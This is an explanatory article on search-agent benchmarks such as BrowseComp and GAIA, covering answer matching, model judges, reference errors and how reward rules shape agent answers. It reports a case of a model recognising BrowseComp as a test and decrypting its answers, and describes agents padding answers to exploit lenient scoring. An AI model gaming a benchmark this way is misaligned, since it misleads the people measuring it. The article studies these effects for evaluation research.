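# Search-agent benchmarks that score one exact answer, and how the scoring shapes what agents do

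## How single-answer search benchmarks work

A search agent is a language model that issues search queries, reads the results and repeats until it gives an answer. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with stored answers. In one common type of benchmark, the agent may run hundreds of searches for a single question but is scored only on whether its short final answer, such as a name, date or number, is correct. Developers also use this score in training. They let a model attempt many questions, reward it when its final answer matches the stored one, and adjust it to make whatever it did in the rewarded attempts more likely. The scoring rule therefore affects how later agents search, as well as how they rank.

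### The search loop

Here is an invented question: "A botanist named a moss after her sister and taught at a school that a shipowner had founded. What was the name of the shipowner's largest ship?" This is a multi-hop question, which means that answering it requires finding several linked facts, in this case the botanist, the school, the shipowner and the ship. Probably no single web page mentions all four.

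The agent first reasons that many shipowners founded schools but few botanists named a moss after a sister, so it searches for the moss. It reads a herbarium's note on plant names that credits the species to Edda Varnholt, then searches for her career. An obituary places her at a girls' school in the port of Tarnvik. A third query turns up the school's founder, Anders Quill, and a fourth leads to a shipping register that lists the *Grey Petrel* as the largest vessel in his fleet. The agent answers "Grey Petrel" and stops. Real attempts are rarely this direct. If the note had named the wrong botanist, the agent would have found no shipowner and would have had to go back. The trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including its reasoning, queries, retrieved text and final answer. The benchmark stores a reference answer, "Grey Petrel", but nothing to compare with the rest of the trajectory.

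*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open recipe for training search agents, uses a simple loop. The model writes its reasoning, queries and answer between different pairs of text markers. When the model closes a query, the surrounding software pauses it, sends the query to a search engine, adds the results to the text and lets the model continue. The loop ends when the model writes an answer or reaches its action limit. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a line telling it to rethink.

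### Hard to solve, easy to mark

A single exact answer is easy to mark. A person or a program can check in a second whether an agent wrote "Grey Petrel". Marking open-ended research, such as a ten-page history of shipping in Tarnvik, takes longer and requires knowledge of the subject, and two competent markers could still disagree. Quick marking matters when a benchmark has more than a thousand questions and dozens of models to rank, and even more in training, where every attempt needs a mark.

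Easy grading is of little use if the question is easy too, so benchmark makers make the answer hard to find but easy to check. They can do both by writing the question backwards. The question writer starts from a known fact, the name of Quill's largest ship, and follows one link at a time from the ship to its owner, to the school, to a teacher, and to a moss, replacing each name with a description. The solver has to go the other way with no name to search for, and each description alone fits many people or places.

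Programs can also write questions this way. *WebSailor-V2*, a project to train open search agents, draws its questions from a dense knowledge graph, which is a network of people, places and things and the relations between them. Besides hiding names, it adds several other kinds of uncertainty. Automation matters for training because the hand-written benchmarks contain only a few hundred to a little over a thousand questions each.

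An author who writes a question backwards from its answer knows that the *Grey Petrel* fits the clues, but not whether anything else does. Another botanist in another port may also have named a moss after a sister and taught at a shipowner's school. An agent that found her would score zero despite having a defensible answer.

### BrowseComp and the other question sets

The best-known benchmark of this type is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in 2025. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, describe the questions as deliberately difficult for both people and language models, with short answers that are easy to mark. They also report that the original dataset contains only questions and answers, without URLs for supporting pages. Someone marking the original therefore has no recorded search path to compare with the agent's. BrowseComp-Plus adds a fixed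 collection of documents with verified evidence.

The *BrowseComp* page in the documentation for EvalScope, a software package that runs benchmarks, describes the procedure. The prompts average 811 characters, and the longest is 2,219. The agent must return an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A language model, called a model judge, then checks whether the final answer means the same as the stored reference answer. The explanation earns no credit. Other benchmarks replace the judge with exact match, which requires the same text after simple clean-up, or token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words.

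Much of the research on search agents uses three other benchmarks alongside BrowseComp. BrowseComp-ZH applies BrowseComp's design to the Chinese-language web. GAIA has 466 questions for general-purpose assistants and tests skills such as reading files and calculating as well as search. xbench-DeepSearch, also in Chinese, tests long searches that end in a short answer.

Training mostly uses older datasets, such as HotpotQA (2018), 2WikiMultiHopQA (2020) and MuSiQue (2022), which contain multi-hop questions with answers in Wikipedia. MuSiQue's questions are single-hop questions joined into chains. Chen and colleagues object to HotpotQA as a test of search because language models have already seen most of Wikipedia in training. Results from Jin and colleagues partly support this objection. Without searching, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, a small model, correctly answered 18.3% of HotpotQA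 and 25.0% of 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only 3.1% of MuSiQue.

Answers to the older questions are also much easier to find. When Chen and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 model a keyword search engine, it scored only 3.86% on BrowseComp-Plus, against 55.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 with the same engine. The two models differ in far more than their training questions, so the gap can't be attributed to those questions alone. Still, Search-R1's low score shows that a training method that works well on Wikipedia questions can fail on nearly all of BrowseComp's.

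### Where BrowseComp scores stand

The strongest systems now answer about nine in ten BrowseComp questions correctly. The figures below come from the developers' own releases.

| Model (developer) | Date | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 9 July 2026 | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July 2026 | 91.2% | – |
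| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 24 July 2026 | 90.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | 91.5% | – |
| Ornith-1.5-397B (DeepReinforce) | November 2026 | 86.6% | – |

The release page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the single-agent scores of both OpenAI models and of Claude Opus 5. R&D World (2026) reproduces the Mythos 5 figures from Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model. Kimi K3's score comes from the model card on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, and LLM Reference quotes Ornith's score from its developer's card. Steel.dev, a leaderboard that collects such announcements, supplies most of the dates and the 92.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI obtained with four agents working in parallel. Scores have risen quickly since December 2025, when OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.2 Pro was 77.9%, according to the same leaderboard.

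The order at the top means little, since GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by only 0.7 percentage points, or about nine of the 1,266 questions. A score near 91% on that many questions has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the whole difference could come from chance in which questions were selected.

The set-up around a model can change its score much more than that. Long searches produce more text than a model can hold at once, and developers handle the excess differently. Steel.dev lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5 at 78.6% when the software discards the history and at 69.0% when it uses a simpler method of condensing it. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, compared search providers and search budgets in August 2026. Its best result for Claude Opus 5 was 89.0%, with a 95% range of 86.2% to 91.3%. A BrowseComp score therefore reflects the model together with its search engine,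 its budget and its method of handling long histories.

High scores may also reflect leaked answers. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that papers, leaderboards and logs increasingly expose benchmark questions and answers. OpenAI encrypts the BrowseComp data it distributes to prevent this, but Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers. A marker who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether the model decrypted it or found it through research.

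### From mark to reward

Earlier ways of teaching a model to search relied on prompts or on worked examples for it to imitate. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) points out that good examples are hard to produce in large numbers. Reinforcement learning does not need such examples. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training adjusts it to score higher. Questions with short reference answers are nearly ideal for this because the benchmark's score can be used unchanged as the training score.

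Search-R1 uses exact match as its whole reward. An attempt earns 1 if the final answer equals the reference and 0 otherwise. This is an answer-only reward, meaning that it doesn't depend on the queries, the pages or the reasoning. Jin and colleagues decided against scoring attempts with a trained model, citing the computation required and the sensitivity of language models to the particular form of a reward in large-scale training. They trained on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of mostly single-hop questions, and let the model search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with each query returning three passages.

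A score of 1 or 0 is not enough to determine how strongly to reinforce an attempt, because success on a hard question is more informative than success on an easy one. The training software therefore needs a baseline to compare the score with. Jin and colleagues tested two methods. PPO, their default, trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO needs no second network because it samples several attempts at the same question and uses their average score as the baseline. *ReSearch* (2025), which appeared in the same month as Search-R1, also trains with GRPO and gives the model no examples of reasoning steps to copy.

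Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the question about the moss and two of them end in "Grey Petrel". The scores are two ones and six zeros, averaging 0.25. Each correct attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The usual form of GRPO then divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.43, giving an advantage of about +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. Training raises the probability of the text in the two successful attempts and lowers it for the other six.

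Training reinforces a successful attempt more strongly when success is rarer. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65, and if seven succeed, each of them gets only +0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Questions that are far beyond the model's ability, or that it always gets right, are therefore almost useless for training with this reward.

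Within an attempt, the same advantage applies to every word the model wrote, including its reasoning, queries and answer. Search-R1 leaves out the retrieved passages, since the model did not write them. With PPO and the 7-billion-parameter model, excluding these passages raised the average exact-match score over seven question sets from 34.3% to 43.1%.

This crude signal does teach models to search. The same model scored 43.3% on HotpotQA, 38.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 19.6% on MuSiQue, although HotpotQA was the only one of the three used in training. A comparison system that retrieved passages once before answering scored 29.9%, 23.5% and 5.8%. The model also searched more often as training went on, although its reward gave no credit for searching itself.

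The reward depends only on the final answer, so it ignores how each of the eight attempts at the moss question got there. Suppose one of the two successes followed the chain from the moss to the shipping register, while the other never identified the botanist and picked a ship from a list of ships from Tarnvik that it came across. Both receive +1.73. Suppose also that one of the failures found Varnholt, the school and Quill but misread the register, while another did not search at all. Both receive −0.58, so training makes the first attempt's good queries less likely along with its misreading. The case for an answer-only reward is that careful searching should succeed more often than luck over many thousands of questions. That case holds only to the extent that bad habits don't produce the right answer.

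## How a final answer is marked right or wrong

To mark an attempt, the benchmark's software finds the final answer in the agent's output and compares it with the reference answer. It either compares the text using fixed rules or passes both answers to a model judge. Fixed rules cost little to run and always give the same mark, but they reject many correct answers. Model judges reject fewer correct answers, but their verdicts depend on the model, its instructions and the software that reads its reply.

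### Finding the answer

An agent that has found the *Grey Petrel* may well write a paragraph about Quill's fleet instead of just the name. Benchmarks therefore specify where the answer should go. GAIA marks the place with the words "FINAL ANSWER", and BrowseComp with a line labelled "Exact Answer". An agent that runs out of steps may not have written an answer. When this happens in *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a multilingual benchmark in BrowseComp's style, the software sends one more message telling the agent to stop using tools and give its best final answer from what it has gathered.

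Extracting the final answer can cause more errors than comparing it with the correct one. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared the verdicts of a GPT-5 judge with those of fixed rules on mathematics questions from Korea's college entrance exam, which involve no searching. The comparison covered the 227 questions with whole-number answers. The rules could find a final answer in 70,431 of 95,072 attempts, or 74%. On those attempts, the judge and the rules agreed 99.31% of the time. The judge was more lenient than the rules in 0.50% of cases and stricter in 0.19%.

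Of the 483 disagreements, 463 involved two rules that treat a number from an answer-like phrase or from the last line as the answer. Typically the rule had picked up an intermediate result from a long derivation, while the judge had used the stated answer. Where the answer was in a marked box or on its own, the rules and the judge disagreed on only 20 of 44,982 attempts. For answers this simple, having a fixed place to write them removes nearly all the disagreements.

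### Comparing the text

Before comparing the agent's answer with the reference answer, the software cleans both. *Memento* (2025), which tests an agent on GAIA, lists the standard steps: put everything in lower case, remove punctuation and articles, and remove extra spaces. For example, "The Lake Geneva." becomes "lake geneva".

Let *a* be the cleaned answer and *r* the cleaned reference. Exact match and cover match are then simple tests:

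- Exact match = 1 if *a* = *r*, otherwise 0
- Cover match = 1 if *r* appears anywhere inside *a*, otherwise 0

Token F1 counts words. Let |*a*| and |*r*| be the numbers of words in each text, and *c* the number they share, where a repeated word counts only as often as it appears in both. Precision *P* is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, and recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

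- *P* = *c* / |*a*|
- *R* = *c* / |*r*|
- F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) = 2*c* / (|*a*| + |*r*|)

If the benchmark stores several acceptable references, the software normally scores the answer against each and keeps the best result.

Suppose a question asks which large lake the Rhône flows through, and the reference is "Lake Geneva".

| Answer | Is it right? | Exact match | Cover match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
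| The Lake Geneva. | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Lake Geneva in Switzerland | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Lac Léman | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Lake Constance | No | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Lake Geneva or Lake Constance | Undecided | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |

"Lake Geneva in Switzerland" has four words, including both words of the reference, so its F1 is 4/6. The undecided answer has five words. It contains "lake" twice, but the reference contains it only once, so two words count as shared and the F1 is 4/7.

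The third and fourth rows show the main weakness of F1. "Lac Léman", the French name for Lake Geneva, scores zero, while the name of a different lake gets half marks because it contains the word "lake". F1 gives "lake" and "Geneva" equal weight, although only "Geneva" identifies which lake is meant.

Cover match allows extra words but ignores how they change the meaning. "Not Lake Geneva but Lake Constance" would score 1 even if the correct answer were Lake Geneva. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found this problem in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, which studied whether small models drop a correct answer after a user objects. A reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains "Mars", so cover match counts it as correct. When they replaced cover match with a model judge, 134 of 772 labels changed for one model and 170 of 792 for the other. The measured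 rate of giving in rose by about 18 and 24 percentage points, respectively. Their experiment provoked such replies, which should be less common in a search agent's answer line.

Very short reference answers cause a different problem. Software that only compares characters will find the reference "7" inside "1874". It can also miss a correct match, as Chen and colleagues found when they labelled which documents contain the answer to each BrowseComp-Plus question. An author's web page may list seven publications without containing the digit 7, so they asked their annotators to judge by meaning.

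### GAIA's answer format

Exact match works much better if the agent knows in advance how to write the answer. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is designed around this idea. Under its instructions, an answer should be a number, as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list. Numbers should have no commas or units such as dollar or percent signs, and text should have no articles or abbreviations. An individual question can override these rules, for example by specifying one decimal place.

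The scoring program then applies what Mialon and colleagues call quasi exact match, which cleans up the answer differently depending on whether the reference is a number, a piece of text or a list. Numbers need separate treatment because the general clean-up described above would strip out signs and decimal points, so one GAIA reference, "+4.6", would also match "-4.6" and "46". GAIA's scorer also accepts some answers that break the formatting rules. In one published example, GPT-4 answers "$89706.00" despite the ban on units and is marked correct.

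Formatting rules can also cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Another published GAIA question asks for an astronaut's surname and a number of minutes, separated by a semicolon, with commas as thousands separators. The stored answer is "White; 5876", without the comma. An agent that followed the instructions exactly would write "White; 5,876", and a program that splits lists at both commas and semicolons would find three items where the reference has two. *MCP-Flow* (2025), which trains models to use external tools, reports an actual formatting failure in which the agent named the correct location but put "INT." in front of it, and the official metric counted the answer as wrong.

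Some researchers avoid these failures by replacing GAIA's scorer with a model judge. *DAGent* (2026) does so to mark all its benchmarks consistently. *ToolAnchor* (2026) also uses a judge, with a short prompt to decide only whether the two answers are equivalent. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean GAIA scores from different papers may not be comparable.

### What a model judge is asked to do

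*BrowseComp-ZH* (2025) reprints the grading prompt that BrowseComp uses. The judge receives the question, the agent's response and the reference answer, but none of the pages that the agent read. It fills in four fields:

1. the final exact answer that it extracts from the response, or "None" if there isn't one
2. its reasoning about whether that answer matches the reference
3. a verdict of "yes" or "no"
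4. the agent's stated confidence, or 100 if the agent gave none

The judge may consider only meaningful differences between the agent's answer and the reference. It may not try to solve the problem or argue for any other answer. It can answer "yes" only if the two match or, for numerical questions, if the agent's value is within a small margin of error. Any inconsistency or ambiguity means "no". These restrictions make the judge's task far easier than the agent's. A model that could never find Quill's largest ship can still recognize that "the Grey Petrel, launched at Tarnvik" names the same ship as "Grey Petrel". The restrictions also require the judge to follow the reference even when it is wrong.

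If the reference is "Lake Geneva", a judge should accept "Lake Geneva in Switzerland" and, if it recognizes the French name, "Lac Léman". It should reject "Lake Constance". None of the text rules gives the correct verdict in all three cases.

The wording of the judge's instructions varies, however. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) keeps BrowseComp's strict rule and describes its judge as allowing abbreviations and aliases but rejecting imprecise or partial answers. *ContextBudget* (2026) accepts an answer more detailed than the reference if the extra information is correct. DAGent's prompt for BrowseComp-Plus lets the judge answer "no" only if the answer is factually incorrect, contradicts the reference or lacks essential identifying information. The judge model also varies. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for BrowseComp-Plus and *ContextBudget* used Qwen3-32B, so two scores on the same questions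 may come from different judges following different instructions.

These differences matter most for an answer that lists several candidates, such as "Lake Geneva or Lake Constance" when the correct answer is Lake Geneva. BrowseComp's prompt has no specific rule for this case, but the answer should fail either way. If the judge decides that the response contains no single final answer, it must extract "None", which cannot match. If it extracts the whole phrase, the ambiguity requires a "no". The answer should also fail under the rule in ContextBudget, because the additional information is incorrect. Under DAGent's wording, judges could reasonably disagree about whether adding a second lake contradicts the reference. An agent that gives only Lake Geneva on the answer line and mentions Lake Constance in its explanation should pass under all three, because the judge compares the final answer.

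A grader can also have a separate score for answers that offer several candidates. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) built a grader that gives these answers a base score of 0.25, compared with 0 for no real answer and 1 for a match.

### How often judges are wrong

The 99.31% agreement on Korean exam questions was for whole-number answers, which are about the easiest to judge. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge for a harder task. Its benchmark asks about South Korean fire-safety rules, and the references are written replies from the National Fire Agency. GPT-4o wrote the answers and also judged whether each was factually correct and sufficiently complete compared with the official reply. Two of the researchers then rated the answers themselves, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond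 chance, and 1 is perfect.

The judge agreed with the human ratings on 88.3% of all answers, wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Since the humans considered 72% of the answers correct, the judge rejected 15% of the correct ones, and measured accuracy fell from 72.0% to 62.1%. Chae and colleagues found that the judge often penalised answers for being more specific than a brief official reply. The answers it wrongly accepted tended to be generic and to leave out a necessary name. The error rate on BrowseComp is probably lower, because a judge has much less to disagree about in the name of a ship than in a legal explanation.

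Feng and colleagues compared all four marking methods on the same answers. They took 998 answers that five older systems had given to general-knowledge questions. People checked the facts for 400 of them and could settle whether the answer was right in 384 cases. The table shows the average credit that each method withheld from correct answers and gave to wrong ones, weighted to represent the whole sample.

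| Method | Credit withheld from correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82.1% | 1.0% |
| Token F1 | 66.6% | 6.9% |
| Cover match | 28.4% | 5.8% |
| Model judge (yes or no) | 19.8% | 2.7% |

The judge beats cover match and F1 in both columns. Exact match accepts the fewest wrong answers but rejects 82.1% of the correct ones. That rate varies with how closely the systems' phrasing follows the references. In a smaller pilot with two newer models, exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Cover match rejected 19 correct answers and accepted two wrong ones.

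Software can also misread a judge's correct verdict. Aamir and Bin Adil's first run produced 190 verdicts of CORRECT, 10 of RETRACTED and none of INCORRECT, which implied that a model with 1.5 billion parameters had answered every trivia question correctly at first. They knew this was false because they had read some of its wrong answers. Their program looked for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT", and because the longer word contains the shorter one, it recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. They fixed it by matching whole words and testing for INCORRECT first. They might not have noticed a bug that skewed the results less. The published description of LiveBrowseComp's scoring is also inconsistent about the verdict format. The prompt asks for "yes" or "no", but the accompanying text describes a program that looks for a reply beginning with "A" or "B".

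None of these studies tested search agents on multi-hop questions. Direct evidence from search benchmarks is thinner:

- *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, compared human and model scores for 50 responses from an agent based on OpenAI's o3. Both used a scale from 0 to 10. The correlation was 0.92, and 92% of the scores differed by at most two points. The judge was somewhat harsher than people on middling answers.
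- ContextBudget reports that two judges with identical prompts differed by less than 1% on BrowseComp-Plus. It adds that the benchmark's creators found a close match between judges and human annotators.
- *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes a search benchmark that sends answers to human experts when automatic matching can't settle them. Two people scored each of these answers, with a kappa of 0.92.

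The results are encouraging, but they don't establish how often a judge wrongly accepts or rejects a BrowseComp answer. VeriWeb measures agreement on a ten-point scale, not on a yes-or-no verdict. Two judges that agree may also both be wrong, especially if the reference answer is wrong.

### References that leave out valid answers

A reference answer may omit another name for the same thing, such as "Lac Léman" for "Lake Geneva". A model judge can often use its own knowledge to match the two names. The reference may also omit a different thing that fits the question equally well, such as the ship of a second shipowner in another port. The judge can't correct that omission, because its instructions forbid it to argue for any answer other than the reference.

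A judge with strict instructions can mark a correct answer wrong if the reference list omits a synonym. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) test models on the language knowledge needed to teach early reading. Their judges accept differences in capital letters, hyphens and spacing but no synonyms, which is close to having a language model perform exact match. During development, they noticed that many models gave the same "wrong" answer to some questions, and that this answer was a valid synonym missing from the reference list. Agreement among models on an unlisted answer is a useful sign that the list may be incomplete, although models can also share a misconception.

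Feng and colleagues tested how such gaps affect a judge, using 26 answers that the original dataset had marked incorrect but their own annotators considered factually correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges also given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. The full grader built on this idea reduced the credit withheld from correct answers to 8.2%, compared with 19.8% for the ordinary yes-or-no judge, but the credit given to wrong answers rose from 2.7% to 7.3%. The method would also be hard to transfer to BrowseComp, where finding the relevant facts is the whole difficulty.

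The best direct figure for errors in a search benchmark's questions comes from *FineVerify* (2026), a method that breaks a question into sub-questions and checks each candidate answer against them. It flagged suspicious cases among 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, and two human reviewers examined those cases, counting an error only if both agreed. They confirmed errors in 10 questions, or 5% of the 200. In some, the question, answer or evidence was inconsistent, and in others more than one answer satisfied every clue. The true share could be higher because the reviewers looked only at flagged cases. The questions had also already passed human verification by Chen and colleagues, which removed several kinds of problem question.

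A 5% error rate in a benchmark matters little when agents score 30%, but the best systems now miss only about 9% of BrowseComp. If the original benchmark has a similar error rate, agents may be able to get a substantial part of that 9% marked right only by giving the same wrong answer as the reference. Differences of a point or less between leading models would then mean even less than sampling error alone would suggest.

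Question writers can look for other valid answers before they publish a question. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) generates training questions from clues that each fit many candidates but should together fit only one. A separate agent then searches for another entity that satisfies the whole question, and if it finds one, the question goes back for repair. The search can miss a valid alternative, so finding none doesn't prove that the answer is unique.

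The alternative is to allow several answers from the start. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) rewrite questions that have a known list of answers so that they ask for any one item, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." This works if the writer knows the full list, which is rarely possible for a question built backwards from a single obscure fact.

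### Strict rules or judgement of meaning

The main argument for text rules is that anyone can repeat them. Exact match gives the same mark every time, costs almost nothing and needs no access to a company's model. Mialon and colleagues also objected in 2023 that model judging depends on having a stronger model than the one under test, and that judges have subtle biases, such as favoring the first option presented. The objection about strength is less serious for short answers than for essays, since the judge is given the reference answer. But model judges are still less repeatable. In Feng and colleagues' test, the yes-or-no judge's scores changed by an average of 0.018 between two runs on the same answers, while exact match scores, by construction, didn't change.

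Exact match can repeat the same error every time, and its errors affect some agents more than others. If the reference answer is "Lake Geneva", exact match rejects "Lake Geneva in Switzerland", even though the agent that wrote it knows as much as one that gave only the name. The ranking therefore partly measures brevity, and using the same rule as a training reward can change how agents write. A judge is fairer for comparing agents with different styles.

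A model judge's unpredictability can be reduced by using several judges. Lelièvre and colleagues take the majority verdict of three judges from three companies. All three agreed on 97.0% of short answers in the Kiswahili half of their benchmark and 92.1% in the English half, and the researchers found no meaningful tendency for a judge to favour its own company's models. That bias is worth checking for because the judge is sometimes also one of the models being tested. In *Fetch-then-Explore* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro both judges the BrowseComp answers and powers one of the three agents tested. The paper acknowledges the overlap and bases its claims on comparisons between versions of the same agent, where a constant bias would cancel out.

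Exact match and a judge also combine well. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a training method, runs exact match first on most of its search questions and calls a judge only when the match fails. This order makes sense because exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer. Most of its errors are rejections of correct answers, which the judge can then fix. For BrowseComp-Plus, the method uses the judge from the start.

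## How the matching rule changes the wording of answers

If the reference answer is "Lake Geneva", exact match marks "Lake Geneva in Switzerland" wrong. When exact match is used as a training reward, it also makes the agent less likely to add "in Switzerland" again. Training with a matching rule therefore shapes how the agent words its answers, and most of the effect can be predicted from the rule's formula. Experiments have confirmed some of these predictions. They have also shown that the rule can change whether the agent answers at all, which affected scores more than wording did.

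### What each rule pays for

Suppose an agent looking for Quill's largest ship has narrowed the choice to the *Grey Petrel* and the *Black Heron*, and each has a 50% chance of being the reference answer. The table shows the average reward for three ways of answering.

| Final answer | Exact match | Cover match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey Petrel | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Grey Petrel, Black Heron | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
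| The largest ship in the Quill fleet was the Grey Petrel | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Under exact match, an agent's expected reward is the probability that its wording is identical to the reference answer's. If a question asks for the name of a ship, for example, the agent does best by committing to one ship and guessing how the question writer wrote its name.

Under cover match, extra text can never lower the reward, so the best policy is to list every candidate answer. Only a length limit stops the list from growing.

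F1 falls in between. Suppose the answer has *n* words, the reference has *m*, and the agent expects *c* of them to match, so that its expected F1 is *F* = 2*c* / (*n* + *m*). It now considers one more word, which has probability *q* of adding a match. The expected score becomes 2(*c* + *q*) / (*n* + *m* + 1), which is higher than before only if

*q* > *c* / (*n* + *m*) = *F* / 2

Adding a word to an answer raises the expected F1 if the word's chance of matching is more than half the agent's current expected F1. An agent certain of "Grey Petrel" expects an F1 of 1, so an extra word helps only if it is more likely than not to be in the reference. If "Grey Petrel" and "Black Heron" are the only candidates and equally likely, an agent that names the first expects 0.5. Any word with more than a 25% chance is then worth adding, and "Black" and "Heron" each have a 50% chance. F1 therefore discourages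 filler but rewards an unsure agent for hedging. With five equally likely two-word names that share no words, naming one scores 0.20 on average and naming all five scores 0.33.

A strict model judge would reward an agent for committing to one ship, as exact match does, but would accept the name however the agent phrased it. A lenient judge could reward lists again. The experiments below don't test either prediction, because they all used text rules in training.

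These calculations identify the best answer under each rule, but a model may never learn to give it, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model tries during training.

### R1-Searcher and ZeroSearch

R1-Searcher, a March 2025 project that trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to search, included an early comparison of exact match, cover match and F1 as rewards. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, describe the comparison as a side experiment with a single random seed, in which F1 did better than exact match on the 7-billion-parameter model.

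The comparison changed the reward's range as well as its matching rule. The exact-match and cover-match rewards ran from −1 to 1, while the F1 reward ran from 0 to 1. Under GRPO, the range alone makes no difference because the advantages are the same on both scales. But the range does matter if the reward also includes another part, such as a fixed penalty for malformed attempts. A penalty of 1 equals the whole gap between right and wrong on a scale from 0 to 1, but only half the gap on a scale from −1 to 1. The result is therefore weak evidence that partial credit caused the improvement.

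Two months later, *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gave a different reason for choosing F1. Its method trains an agent with a language model that imitates a search engine, which avoids the cost of real searches. In preliminary experiments with an exact-match reward, the agent tended to write very long answers, which raised its chance of including the correct one. Sun and colleagues switched to F1 to stop this. They give no figures for the effect, and they also retrained their Search-R1 baseline with F1, so their main results don't compare the two rewards.

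Sun and colleagues' explanation is odd, because strict exact match gives no credit to an answer that contains the reference among other words. Cover match does give credit to such answers and would produce the long answers they describe, so their reward may have been a containment test that they called exact match. However, they define exact match as equality after clean-up when they describe their evaluation, and they don't say how the preliminary reward computed a match, so their account doesn't settle the question. If the test did require equality, something other than the reward must have made the answers long.

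### F1 and exact match in Search-R1++

Xu, Lu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (February 2026). They rebuilt Search-R1 and changed one part of its training at a time. To compare rewards, they used PPO and a prompt that asks the model to search or answer without writing out its reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters and tested them on seven question sets. The table gives the average scores, including those for F1+, a modified reward described below.

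| Training reward | Exact match, 7B | F1, 7B | Exact match, 3B | F1, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| F1+ | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

The F1 reward produced longer answers than exact match. Over the first 250 training steps, while training was still stable, the mean length was 2.85 with F1 and 2.42 with exact match, and the 90th percentile was 4 with F1 and 3 with exact match. (The paper doesn't say whether the unit is words or tokens.) This fits the prediction that F1 tolerates an extra word, but answers this short leave little room to list several candidates. If the agents learned to hedge that way, they rarely did so at this stage.

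Xu and colleagues attribute the lower final scores to longer answers, but length can't be the whole explanation. Extra words ruin an exact match, yet a model trained on F1 should at least score higher when F1 is the test, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.025 lower.

The more serious problem was that the agent stopped answering. During training with F1, the overall score fell sharply several times, and each time the share of attempts that contained an answer also fell. Accuracy on the questions the agent did answer stayed fairly steady. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance. They argue that the model drifts towards giving no answer because doing so is simpler and earns the same zero as a wrong answer.

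Equal rewards for blank and wrong answers make the collapse possible, but they don't explain why it happened with F1 and not with exact match in this experiment, since exact match also rewards the two equally. F1 should make answering more attractive, because a wrong answer that shares a word with the reference gets partial credit. Answer avoidance also isn't unique to F1, since in another experiment in the same paper, a model trained with exact match and a prompt that required written reasoning ended up refusing to answer too.

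The remedy was to make skipping a step cost something. With *S* equal to 1 if the agent made no search and *B* equal to 1 if it gave no answer, the new reward is

F1+ = F1 − 0.1*S* − 0.1*B*

A perfect answer after at least one search still earns 1, and a perfect answer from memory earns 0.9. After a search, a completely wrong answer earns 0 and no answer earns −0.1, so answering now always scores at least slightly higher than stopping.

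F1+ ended the collapse and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's exact-match score from 0.391 to 0.429. That is only 0.007 higher than the score with the exact-match reward, and F1+ scored lower on two of the seven question sets. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it scored higher on all seven. However, Xu and colleagues never added the two penalties to the exact-match reward, so the experiment shows that the penalties fix F1 but not that F1 with penalties beats exact match with penalties.

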